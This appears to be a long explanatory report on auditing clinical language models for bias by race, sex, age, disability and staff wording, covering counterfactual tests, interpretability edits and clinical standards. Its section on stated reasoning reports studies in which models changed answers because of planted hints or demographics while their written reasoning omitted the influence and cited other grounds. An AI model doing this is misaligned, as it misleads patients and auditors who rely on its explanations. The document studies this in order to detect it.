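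Zhang also showed how a patient's circumstances could lead to a racial gap. GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency, and in the hospital's data White patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive by ambulance. The model would therefore tend to give White patients higher priority. Zhang did not measure the size of this gap. As in the "frequent visitor" example, it would depend on how much weight the model gives to ambulance arrival and how much arrival by ambulance differs by race.

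Several of the sentence pairs contain medical information that could justify a different triage level, even though Zhang removed some of this information from ChatGPT's drafts. The night-shift worker "reports frequent fatigue." The patient who lives nearby arrived within 10 minutes of the first symptom, while the one who lives far away faced long delays. Someone discharged from the hospital within the past two weeks may well be at higher risk.

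Philip Jarrett and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *npj Digital Medicine* by taking patients' outcomes into account. For example, adding a psychiatric history might move a patient with chest pain down the queue. That may do no harm if patients like this usually turn out to be fine, but it could be fatal if this patient was having a heart attack. According to Young and Matthews, Jarrett and colleagues found harmful changes in priority from psychiatric history, frequent-visitor status, homelessness, age and substance use, but none from race, language or insurance.

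This is stronger evidence of harm than Zhang's because it does not treat every change as an error. It also suggests an audit limited to race and insurance could miss the patients most at risk. Psychiatric history is especially important under Section 1557 because many psychiatric conditions are disabilities, and people with these conditions are more likely to be homeless and to make frequent visits.

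The direction of an effect can differ between models. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on children's emergency cases. In one model, stating a race changed 3–5% of triage levels, whichever race it was. When substance use was mentioned, that model rated 5% of cases more urgent and 3% less urgent, while another rated 7% more urgent and 20% less urgent.

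Their housing results show why auditors need to check the direction of changes as well as how often they occur. In the second model, stable housing and homelessness each changed about 18% of triage levels, but nearly all the changes for stable housing were toward less urgency, and most of those for homelessness were toward more. Jarrett and colleagues, by contrast, found that this homelessness cue could cause harm, so a hospital can't assume that a result from another model or patient population applies to its own.

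### How staff describe the patient

A nurse can record the same fact in a neutral or a dismissive way. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote one neutral case for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain. They replaced up to 21 phrases in each case with stigmatizing ones, leaving vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. Some replacements expressed doubt, as when a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who insists that his pain is "still a 10." Others blamed or disparaged the patient.

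Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each chose among four treatment options for the cases. The least responsive option scored 0, the two intermediate options 50 and the most comprehensive 100. Stigmatizing wording lowered the scores of all nine models. A single sentence lowered scores significantly, and more sentences generally lowered them further. Expressions of doubt lowered scores more than blame or disparagement did.

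Huang and colleagues also varied the patient's name, age, sex and race, producing 128 versions of each case. These changes had far less effect than the staff's wording. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a note could contain up to 21 stigmatizing phrases but only one race. The study also covers only four medical situations, since all 128 versions of a case describe the same one.

Some of the replacements also changed the facts. The neutral version said the patient's movement "is limited by discomfort," and changing this to a "poor effort" removes a symptom. "Narcotic dependent" suggests a diagnosis, while the neutral version says only that the patient regularly needs opioids for pain crises. Replacing "still has" with "insists" is better evidence because it leaves the reported pain at 10.

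Fibromyalgia showed the largest average drop in treatment scores, perhaps because no laboratory test confirms it. This case also comes closest to a test of disability bias, since one option was to complete forms for workplace accommodations. A disabled patient could lose a job if software discouraged a doctor from completing those forms because a nurse sounded skeptical.

Stigmatizing wording probably adds little to the average racial gap in a hospital's care. HealthDay reported that terms undermining credibility appeared in only 0.82% of 13 million notes. Even if Black patients' notes contain them twice as often, the difference in frequency is around one percentage point. But the effect could be large and lasting for a patient whose note contains such a term. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff can copy phrases such as "poor historian" from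 one visit's note to the next.

Having the models reason for longer before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having a model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, apparently because the models often failed to recognize the stigmatizing phrases.

A specially trained detector may do better. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a small Llama model trained on intensive care notes correctly classified 97% of test notes and 98% of notes from another health system. A hospital could use a detector like this to find real phrases for its tests, but staff would have to review the notes it flagged. If 0.82% of notes were stigmatizing and the detector correctly classified 97% of both stigmatizing and other notes, about four out of five flagged notes would be false alarms.

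### When the cue is also a medical fact

Homelessness should change some clinical decisions, because a patient without a refrigerator can't safely store insulin for long and a patient without a phone may not hear about an abnormal test result. A model that ignored housing could write a dangerous discharge plan. But homelessness doesn't justify rating a broken wrist as less painful. Auditors can partly separate the justified effects of homelessness on a model's answers from the unjustified ones.

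An auditor can have clinicians rate the relevance of each cue before anyone sees the model's answers. They should rate it for a particular decision, since housing can be irrelevant to a pain rating but essential to a discharge plan. The auditor then looks first for effects where the clinicians agreed there should be none. Zhang's sentences show why this step needs clinicians and not only a chatbot's suggestions.

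Clinicians may disagree with each other or share the bias the test is meant to find. The medical students in *The MedPerturb Dataset* agreed only modestly about whether patients needed care, scoring 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor should report how much the raters agreed and keep the disputed cues separate.

Matched cues, which have the same medical meaning but different social associations, offer a cleaner test. For disability, "uses a wheelchair" and "wheelchair-bound" describe the same mobility, so a difference in the model's responses comes from the wording. A deaf patient with a sign language interpreter and a hearing patient with a Spanish interpreter both need an interpreter, but only the first has a disability. That comparison also changes apparent national origin, so the auditor should add a third version with an interpreter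 for another spoken language.

To test for age bias, an auditor can add the word "elderly" to a note that already says "78-year-old man." The word adds nothing to the stated age, so it should not change the diagnosis. Replacing "lives at home" with "lives in a nursing home" is a weaker test because nursing home residents are usually frailer. A better test would compare a nursing home resident with someone of the same age whose daughter provides the same help with bathing, meals and medication.

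Exact matches are rare, though. "Wheelchair-bound," for example, might suggest to some readers that the patient cannot stand at all. And while matching can show that a model responds badly to that phrase, it cannot show whether the model gives wheelchair users worse care when the note is respectful.

When a circumstance has no good match, the auditor can state the clinically relevant fact that the cue might imply. Suppose a model recommends sending home 80% of housed patients with diabetes but only 50% of homeless ones. The auditor adds to both versions that the patient has no refrigerator and no phone. If the model now sends home 55% of the housed patients and 50% of the homeless ones, most of the original 30-point difference came from those two problems, and the remaining 5 points need another explanation.

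The same method works for a patient with chest pain and a history of panic disorder. Panic attacks can cause chest pain, so the history might reasonably affect the diagnosis when the note contains little else. The auditor can give both versions of the note a blood test result that clearly shows heart damage. If the psychiatric history still lowers the patient's priority, the model is probably making the dangerous error that Jarrett and colleagues looked for.

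An added fact can hide the cue's effect if it is so decisive that the model gives every patient the same answer. The auditor should therefore also try a less decisive fact, such as a borderline blood test result. If a difference remains, it does not prove bias, because homelessness is associated with more health risks than anyone can list. Each added fact also makes the test case less like the brief note a triage nurse would write.

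## Examining the model's stated reasoning and internal activity

When a name or phrase changes a model's answer, an auditor can look for the cause in the reasoning the model writes out before answering and in the numbers it computes while processing the clinical note. Anyone can read the written reasoning, but it often leaves out what drove the answer. The numbers are a more direct record, but interpreting them requires an open-weight model and a specialist.

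### Does the written reasoning mention what drove the answer?

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. If a triage model's reasoning about Keisha Washington included the claim that Black patients exaggerate pain, the auditor would have little need for statistics to detect bias. Bias is harder to detect when the reasoning discusses only her flank pain and creatinine, because her race may still have influenced the answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it discloses what influenced the answer. They usually test this by introducing an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

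In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted misleading patterns in prompts, and models followed the patterns without mentioning them, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on questions about social stereotypes, the models often gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds.

Later studies tested models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues added a line recommending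 a wrong option to 100 medical exam questions. The three commercial models tested chose that option 74–85% of the time.

Developers train models to handle a patient's race carefully, unlike a planted hint. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, came closer to the clinical problem by giving models résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female applicants for interview 10–11 percentage points more often than others. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision had flipped.

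| Influence on the answer | Model | How often the text mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in a general question | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Hint in a general question | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Hint in a general question | 12 open-weight models | 40–90%, depending on the model |
| Wrong hint in a medical question | Claude 4.1 Opus | 51% |
| Wrong hint in a medical question | ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost never |
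| Applicant's race or sex | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 of 63 résumés |

Disclosure rates depend partly on which text the auditor can see. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A hospital that receives only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgments, and developers of commercial models often withhold the working text. The scoring is also uncertain, as Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

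### What silence and mention each show

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention race, that is weak evidence that race didn't matter. Finding no mention in 63 résumé decisions is compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to about 5%. The true rate for résumés could be somewhat higher, because some of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, leaving nothing to disclose. Suppose race decides 30 of a hospital's 1,000 triage answers, and the stated reasoning discloses this 5% of the time. An auditor who read all 1,000 would find one or two disclosures on average, and would have about a one in five chance of finding none.

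Reading a model's reasoning for two versions of a case side by side is more useful than reading either alone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and each looks reasonable alone. In a pain case, the equivalent would be reasoning that calls the same flank pain "severe" for one patient and "out of proportion to the findings" for another.

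*MEDEQUALQA* (2025) found that swapping a patient's pronouns sometimes changed a model's reasoning but not its diagnosis. That could be an early warning of bias, but reasoning also varies between runs of the same prompt, so the auditor needs to rerun prompts here as well.

A mention of race doesn't prove that the model used it. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests on hiring, loans and university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more than the other six models. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it mentioned applicants' demographics and called them irrelevant. An auditor who searched for racial terms would flag Grok and pass models whose decisions changed with race but whose responses didn't mention it. To check whether a mention affected the decision, the auditor needs a counterfactual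 test.

A model's medical reasoning may also have little to do with its answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited one detail in medical exam questions, such as changing the patient's age or sex, or replacing "acute" with "chronic." In 72.9% of these edits, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the altered questions they reviewed, so keeping it was usually acceptable. But the reasoning sometimes described the old question, as when Llama 3.1 was asked about chronic mountain sickness and reasoned about the acute form. Corrupting the reasoning also barely changed accuracy. These were mostly small models answering exam questions, and stronger models may depend more on their reasoning in difficult cases.

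A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model's explanation reflects how it reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations for correct clinical answers were often less faithful than explanations for wrong ones. In Matton's *Walk the Talk?* (2025), some explanations of medical answers were misleading about which evidence had influenced the model.

Arcuschin and colleagues offer a way to look for influences on a model's decisions that are missing from its stated reasoning. A language model reads about 30 sample cases, proposes factors that might matter, and writes versions of the cases with and without each one. Their software then keeps the factors that shift decisions but rarely appear in the reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases they planted in a model. It also found influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as formal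 writing in loan applications. A hospital could use it on triage notes to find influential phrases, like "frequent visitor", that nobody thought to test. Clinicians would have to check the rewritten notes, since a quality check in the original study rejected 42% of the proposed factors, mostly because the rewrites also changed something else.

### How to examine a model's internal activity

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often thousands, called its activations. These numbers depend on the surrounding text, so the activations for "pain" in Keisha Washington's note may contain information about her age or race.

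A *probe* tests whether they do. A researcher runs the model on notes from patients whose race is known, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict race from them. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, used a standard form:

P(race = c) = softmax(Wh + b)꜀

Here h is the list of activations, averaged over the tokens in the text. Training sets the weights W and the constants b, which give each racial group a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts race better than chance on new notes, the activations contain information about race.

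A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

*Activation patching* does this by copying activations from one run into another. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, ran a model on "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for the word "Male." They then asked for a description of a patient with multiple sclerosis and inserted the saved numbers at the same layer while the model processed the name of the disease. They measured the effect as

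rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it. A rise from 6% to 53% gives a score of 0.5, meaning that the patch achieved half of the largest possible increase. Repeating this at every layer and token shows where the information has most influence.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, and can then strengthen it or turn it off. The names need checking in medicine. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature labeled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

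These interventions are better evidence than a probe that the model uses a patient's attribute, but they can exaggerate how much. Researchers often amplify the activations they insert, which may put the model in a state that no real clinical note would produce.

### What researchers found in clinical tasks

Ahsan and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, a small open model, to invent patients with multiple sclerosis. Of these patients, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients. When the researchers patched one middle layer and at least doubled the activations, every invented patient was male, and the rest of the description stayed largely intact. Race was harder to change. It affected both early and middle layers, and patching several neighboring layers worked better than patching one.

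They then used patching to assign a sex or race to real hospital summaries of 1,000 patients with anxiety, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for White patients. When the researchers stated the attribute in words instead, the differences were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 points for race. The patched result varied widely across four wordings of the question, and the researchers had doubled the activations, so the larger racial difference under patching is not good evidence that the stated label hid half of the effect. They also found small differences in how highly the model ranked the correct diagnosis, but they tested only one case for sex and one for race.

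Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoders to look for representations of race in two small Gemma 2 models. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes they studied mentioned race, yet the activation strength of one feature predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.72 in the larger model and 0.63 in the smaller one. The feature responded to "African American," but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

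Turning this feature up made the smaller model answer "yes" 51 percentage points more often, and the larger one 80 points more often, when asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up a feature for White patients lowered the rate by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. The researchers had chosen the strength of the edit partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the 51- and 80-point increases are weak evidence about ordinary notes. The difference between the Black and White features is more informative. The prompt made the models state the patient's race, but they never cited it as a reason in their explanations.

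Turning the feature off reduced stereotyping in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and turning the feature off lowered it to 46%.

The edit largely failed on realistic cases. Ahsan and Wallace inserted "African-American" or "white" into hospital summaries and asked models whether the patient was at risk of a condition such as uterine fibroids. They also used the Q-Pain cases to ask about pain treatment. Race shifted the models' preference between "yes" and "no" in all five tests. The largest shift was equivalent to going from 50% "yes" for a White patient to about 62% for a Black patient. Switching off every race-related feature they could find made no difference in three tests and reduced the gap slightly in two. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race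 worked better, reducing the gap in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, is consistent with this. Editing the model's activations showed that racial information affected its decisions, but sparse autoencoders found no race features. A hospital that searches for a race feature and finds none therefore has little evidence that the model ignores race.

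Hu and colleagues compared explicit mentions of race with indirect cues, such as a need for an interpreter, in sentences from clinical notes. They asked three open models to guess race from the indirect cues alone. Llama 3.1 classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Each model's most common error disappeared when the researchers reversed the activity of a small group of neurons linked to explicit words for the wrongly chosen race. This is a modest result, because the models had only three options and the edit suppressed one of them. Stronger edits made the models unstable, and at the highest setting Qwen2.5 gave no usable answer 63% of the time.

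In Llama, the neurons linked to indirect cues for Asian patients were more active than those linked to explicit words, but editing them changed the answers less. Hu and colleagues did not test whether any of these neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

### Editing out bias in hiring

Karvonen and Marks had much more success with internal edits. They first found that, with a simple prompt, instructions against discrimination kept racial gaps below 2 percentage points in four open models. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap grew to 11 points in favor of Black applicants despite the same instructions.

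To remove it, they averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about White people, and drew a line between the two averages. They moved every applicant to the midpoint of that line:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction of the line, v·u is the applicant's position along it, and m is the midpoint. If the average position is 2 for White applicants and 6 for Black applicants, the edit moves every applicant to 4 and changes nothing else in the activations. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex at every layer and every token.

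The remaining gap was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had found the direction using other prompts. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower on a general knowledge exam.

Some newer work supports editing over prompting. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that internal edits reduced dialect bias more than prompting did in all six models tested, though on one measure the reduction was only 7–21%. In medicine, *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that its edits reduced but did not eliminate errors caused by irrelevant features in clinical classification. It recommends more validation before clinical use.

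### What would have to hold in medicine

A hospital could use the hiring method only if it had access to the model's weights or help from the developer. It would also have to show that a direction learned from short, artificial prompts still works in long clinical notes. Ahsan and Wallace's results are discouraging, but they edited selected features, mostly at one layer, in smaller models, while Karvonen and Marks shifted the activations at every layer. The different results may be due as much to this difference in method as to the difference between résumés and medical notes. Testing the hiring method on clinical notes would help settle this.

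The edit also assumes that the attribute should not influence the decision. That is reasonable for race in a pain rating, but moving every patient to the midpoint between male and female could damage a model's answers about pregnancy or prostate disease. Age has no single pair of groups to average. Disability may need a separate direction for each condition, and an edit, like redaction, could remove facts that clinicians need. A hospital should therefore limit an edit to particular decisions and measure the model's clinical accuracy for each patient group before and after, because a general knowledge exam could easily miss the harm.

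An edit may also leave the original information in the model, where it could still affect answers that nobody tested. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several methods of changing the gender represented inside Llama 2. After one common method, the model favored words for the new gender in 92.6% of cases, but newly trained probes recovered the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the edit. The most thorough method lowered that recovery rate to 63.3%, but it also made probes 6.7 percentage points less accurate at identifying people's professions.

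A successful edit may not last. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the parts of a model associated with bias can shift with further training and can overlap with parts needed for other tasks.

A hospital that never edits its live model could still edit a test copy to investigate a counterfactual result. In the "frequent visitor" example, the auditor could neutralize the race direction in the copy and measure the phrase's 25-point effect again. If the effect falls to 5 points, the phrase probably had its effect mainly through the patient's inferred race. If it stays at 25, the model may be responding to the phrase itself, or the edit may have failed to remove race. To help distinguish these explanations, the auditor could train a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe still predicts race, the edit was incomplete.

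## Deciding which differences are clinically justified

When a patient's sex or age changes a model's answer, someone has to decide whether the change is clinically justified. A model should consider ovarian cancer only in patients who have ovaries, and should lower a drug's dose for a 90-year-old whose kidneys clear it slowly. An audit that counted these differences as bias would push the hospital toward a worse model.

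Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added each of six descriptions of a patient's race and sex to the start of 150 medical exam questions and compared six models' answers with their answers to the original questions. Of 5,400 answers, 20.3% changed. No clinician checked whether any of the changes were appropriate, and some may have been. If a question did not open with the patient's age, the software added "45-year-old," even when the case was about a newborn.

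With an answer key, auditors can count how many answers are wrong instead of how many change with the patient's demographics. In a study cited by Young and Matthews, researchers did this with 801 exam cases and found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between patient groups across twelve models. But real clinical decisions rarely have an answer key, so auditors need another standard.

### Where the standard can come from

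Published guidelines are the most convenient standard. If a guideline recommends the same drug for men and women, a model that recommends different ones has probably made a mistake. But guidelines have contained race corrections, so an auditor who relied on them in 2019 would have marked a model down for leaving race out of the kidney function formula. Guidelines also conflict with each other. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* reports that Singapore's 2023 heart-risk score still uses ethnicity, while the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations do not. Whether a model's answer passes the audit could therefore depend on which country's guidelines the auditor uses.

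Disease prevalence is a common standard for judging what a model assumes about a group. According to Young and Matthews's summary, a 2024 *Lancet Digital Health* study by Travis Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 misrepresented the demographic mix of medical conditions and wrote stereotyped cases. Models can also exaggerate a real difference, as OLMo-7B did when it made nearly all of its invented multiple sclerosis patients women. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four models with a US national health survey and found that the patients were believable individually but did not resemble any real population as a group.

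Prevalence is a weaker standard for judging one patient's care. Suppose a disease affects 3% of one group and 1% of another. Before any tests, a model can reasonably rank the disease higher for a patient from the first group. But if a patient from each group has a test result that is 1,000 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, their chances of having it are 97% and 91%, and both probably need the same treatment. Ahsan and Wallace similarly argue that population-wide correlations should not affect the result when a model searches a patient's history for evidence of a diagnosis. Recorded prevalence also depends on whom doctors test. If they seldom test Black women for a disease, a model that matches the recorded prevalence will repeat the omission.

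Panels of clinicians can judge cases that no guideline covers. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) presented EquityMedQA, a set of 4,619 questions meant to provoke biased answers. The researchers collected 17,099 ratings, mostly of Google's Med-PaLM 2, from 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 members of the public. For pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity or circumstances, the physicians and equity experts first judged whether the ideal answers would differ. For instance, a White woman and a Black man should get different advice about breast cancer risk, but the same formula for kidney function.

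The raters often disagreed about this. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.47 among physicians and 0.26 among equity experts. With three possible responses, that means two physicians agreed about 64% of the time and two equity experts about 50%. On a second measure, which adjusts for how often raters chose each response, agreement was 0.28 among physicians and −0.07 among equity experts, so the equity experts agreed no more than expected by chance.

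The choice of raters also affects how much bias an audit reports. On one set of 238 questions, a majority of physicians found bias in 1.7% of answers, a majority of equity experts in 8%, and a majority of the public in 21%. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), experts found bias in about a third of GPT-4o's answers to adversarial questions, but a different panel might have found a very different share. Panels can also miss plain errors, as when most of Pfohl and colleagues' raters did not object to Med-PaLM 2 recommending kidney calculators that use race.

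Physicians also disagree about matters other than fairness. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of chatbots' answers to health questions in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Usually only two physicians graded each case, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded 911 items and scored 0.51 on a similar agreement scale.

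Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. Bias audits deliberately use borderline cases, so auditors should expect more disagreement than average. Missing information in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving the panel fuller cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

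A panel is more useful if it chooses the best answer before the test, because researchers can then tell which patients got a worse one. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, experts had named the best diagnosis for each of 19 cases. Changing patients' demographic details significantly moved that diagnosis up or down the model's list in 11 cases for the Chinese models Qwen and Baichuan and in 5 for Ernie. In a case of panic attack, Qwen included the experts' diagnosis in its top three 98.3% of the time for patients with little education and 30.8% of the time for highly educated patients.

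The remaining standard is patient outcomes, which can contradict a panel's judgment. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked seven models which preventive services to discuss with two invented patients, and compared their choices with those of 137 physicians. For one patient in a short visit, GPT-4.1-mini agreed least with the physicians (a correlation of 0.48, against an average of 0.83 across all models and visits). Yet it was one of the best models for that visit when judged by years of life, because the services it chose were worth a median of 2.43 years each, compared with 1.76 across the models and physicians together.

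Those life-years were projections. Recorded outcomes are more direct evidence, but they reflect past care. If doctors have missed heart attacks in women, the records will undercount them, and a model that plays down women's chest pain will look accurate.

### When the same answer is the wrong answer

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do perfectly on 32 of them by never distinguishing between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction. For example, a US employer may have to make an exception to a no-headwear rule for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They scored ten models on two measures:

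difference awareness = A / (A + M)

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A is the number of questions where the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, M is the number where it should have but didn't, and W is the number where it does but shouldn't. GPT-4o scored 0.97 or more on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these.

The questions do not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, but a hospital could use the same measures. Suppose an auditor writes 100 cases in which a deaf patient needs something that a hearing patient doesn't, such as an interpreter, and 100 in which deafness is irrelevant, such as deciding how urgently to treat a broken wrist. If the model makes the right change in 60 of the first 100 and an unjustified change in 20 of the others, its difference awareness is 0.60. Its contextual awareness is 0.75, because 60 of its 80 changes were justified.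 A model that ignored deafness would get a perfect score on a flip-rate test but zero for difference awareness.

Instructing a model to be fair can make it worse at judging which differences are justified. Wang and colleagues tried four anti-bias prompts on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation denied it after the prompt. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which an equity-themed prompt led models to assume patient characteristics that the case did not mention. Across the 47 models, a small share of answers changed from right to wrong as a result. In one case, a model changed a correct diagnosis of silent thyroiditis to Hashimoto's disease.

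*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they have to identify the differences and make the decision in one step. Separating the steps improved results across ten models. A hospital could have its model list which patient characteristics matter for a decision, and why, before making it. The hospital would have to test whether this works on clinical notes.

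### Race, sex, age and disability

Race itself rarely causes a disease, but it can indicate ancestry, skin color or exposure to poor living conditions. *Bias in medical AI* argues that race is an unreliable proxy for genetic differences and that doctors should identify the social or biological cause it stands in for as precisely as they can. One EquityMedQA question describes a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly short of breath although the oxygen monitor reads 98%. A good answer warns that pulse oximeters can read too high on darker skin, and a model that ignored race would omit this warning. Because the error depends on skin color, an auditor can replace "Black" with "dark-skinned" and check that the warning remains.

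In other cases race has no plausible relevance. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* collected 25,380 recommendations from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, based on 705 dental X-rays. Adding a race or sex label to the prompt shifted some of each model's recommendations, but the largest average shift was less than 6% of one step on the rating scale. A shift that small may be negligible, but it could also mean that up to about 1 patient in 17 moved a whole step, so an auditor should look at individual changes before dismissing the average.

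Differences in care by sex should usually be justified by the patient's anatomy, hormones or pregnancy status. A woman whose ovaries have been removed does not need the same list of possible diagnoses as one who has them, and a transgender man may still have ovaries. Tsintsiper and colleagues designed 50 cases in which sex should not affect the initial diagnostic approach. When they stated the patient's sex and asked models for the five most likely diagnoses, the lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58–78% of cases, depending on the model.

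These figures probably overstate the bias. The researchers did not compare repeated lists for patients of the *same* sex, and the lists diverged more at higher model temperatures, which suggests some of the difference was random. Even when a case calls for the same initial tests in both sexes, the fifth most likely diagnosis can also legitimately differ. Auditors could give more weight to differences in the top diagnosis, or to dangerous diagnoses that appear for only one sex.

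Age is relevant to so many clinical decisions that the regulator expects its use to be justified more often than the use of race. But this general relevance does not justify every difference. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested models that take speech as input and found that four of six recommended surgery at significantly different rates depending on the patient's age. One gap of 11.8 percentage points could mean that older patients go untreated, or it could reflect the higher risks of surgery in old age. Stating the same frailty and other illnesses in the younger and older versions of a case would help auditors distinguish between these explanations.

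Identical treatment is most likely to cause harm when patients differ in disability. The 2025 letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights gives the example of a flowchart for rationing emergency care in a crisis, which could discriminate if it predicted how well disabled patients would respond to treatment without assessing them individually, or without allowing for the extra time that some need to respond. A triage score that depends on following spoken commands could make a deaf patient seem sicker than a hearing one. A model that tells every patient to phone the clinic if their fingers go numb leaves a deaf patient without a usable way to get help. An audit should therefore check that disability changes the accommodations a model suggests but doesn't change unrelated treatment.

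### Should a model ever use race?

People who agree about ovaries and interpreters may still disagree about race. Take an invented model's output:

> Black man, 52, uses cocaine, high blood pressure. Three-year risk of a cardiovascular event: 31%. Refer to cardiology.

If the note lists his race as White instead, the model estimates 28%. The hospital refers patients at 30% or above, so the White man gets no referral.

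People who would exclude race from clinical reasoning altogether would fail this output because one word changed the patient's care. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* gives two of their main reasons: using race perpetuates the false idea that race is biological, and the categories are too broad, particularly for people of mixed background. They would have the model request information about the causes that race stands in for, such as untreated high blood pressure. But the hospital may underestimate some patients' risk until it can measure those causes.

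Others would allow race where there is evidence that using it helps patients, and they might accept the output. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Most of that gap disappeared once the formula included other risk factors, but a formula without race would still have underestimated an average-risk Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. *Predictably unequal* argues that using race to decide who gets a scarce good, such as a donor organ, raises different ethical issues from using it to help a patient decide whether to take a statin. The output is therefore easier to defend if the cardiology clinic has room for everyone than if each referral displaces another patient.

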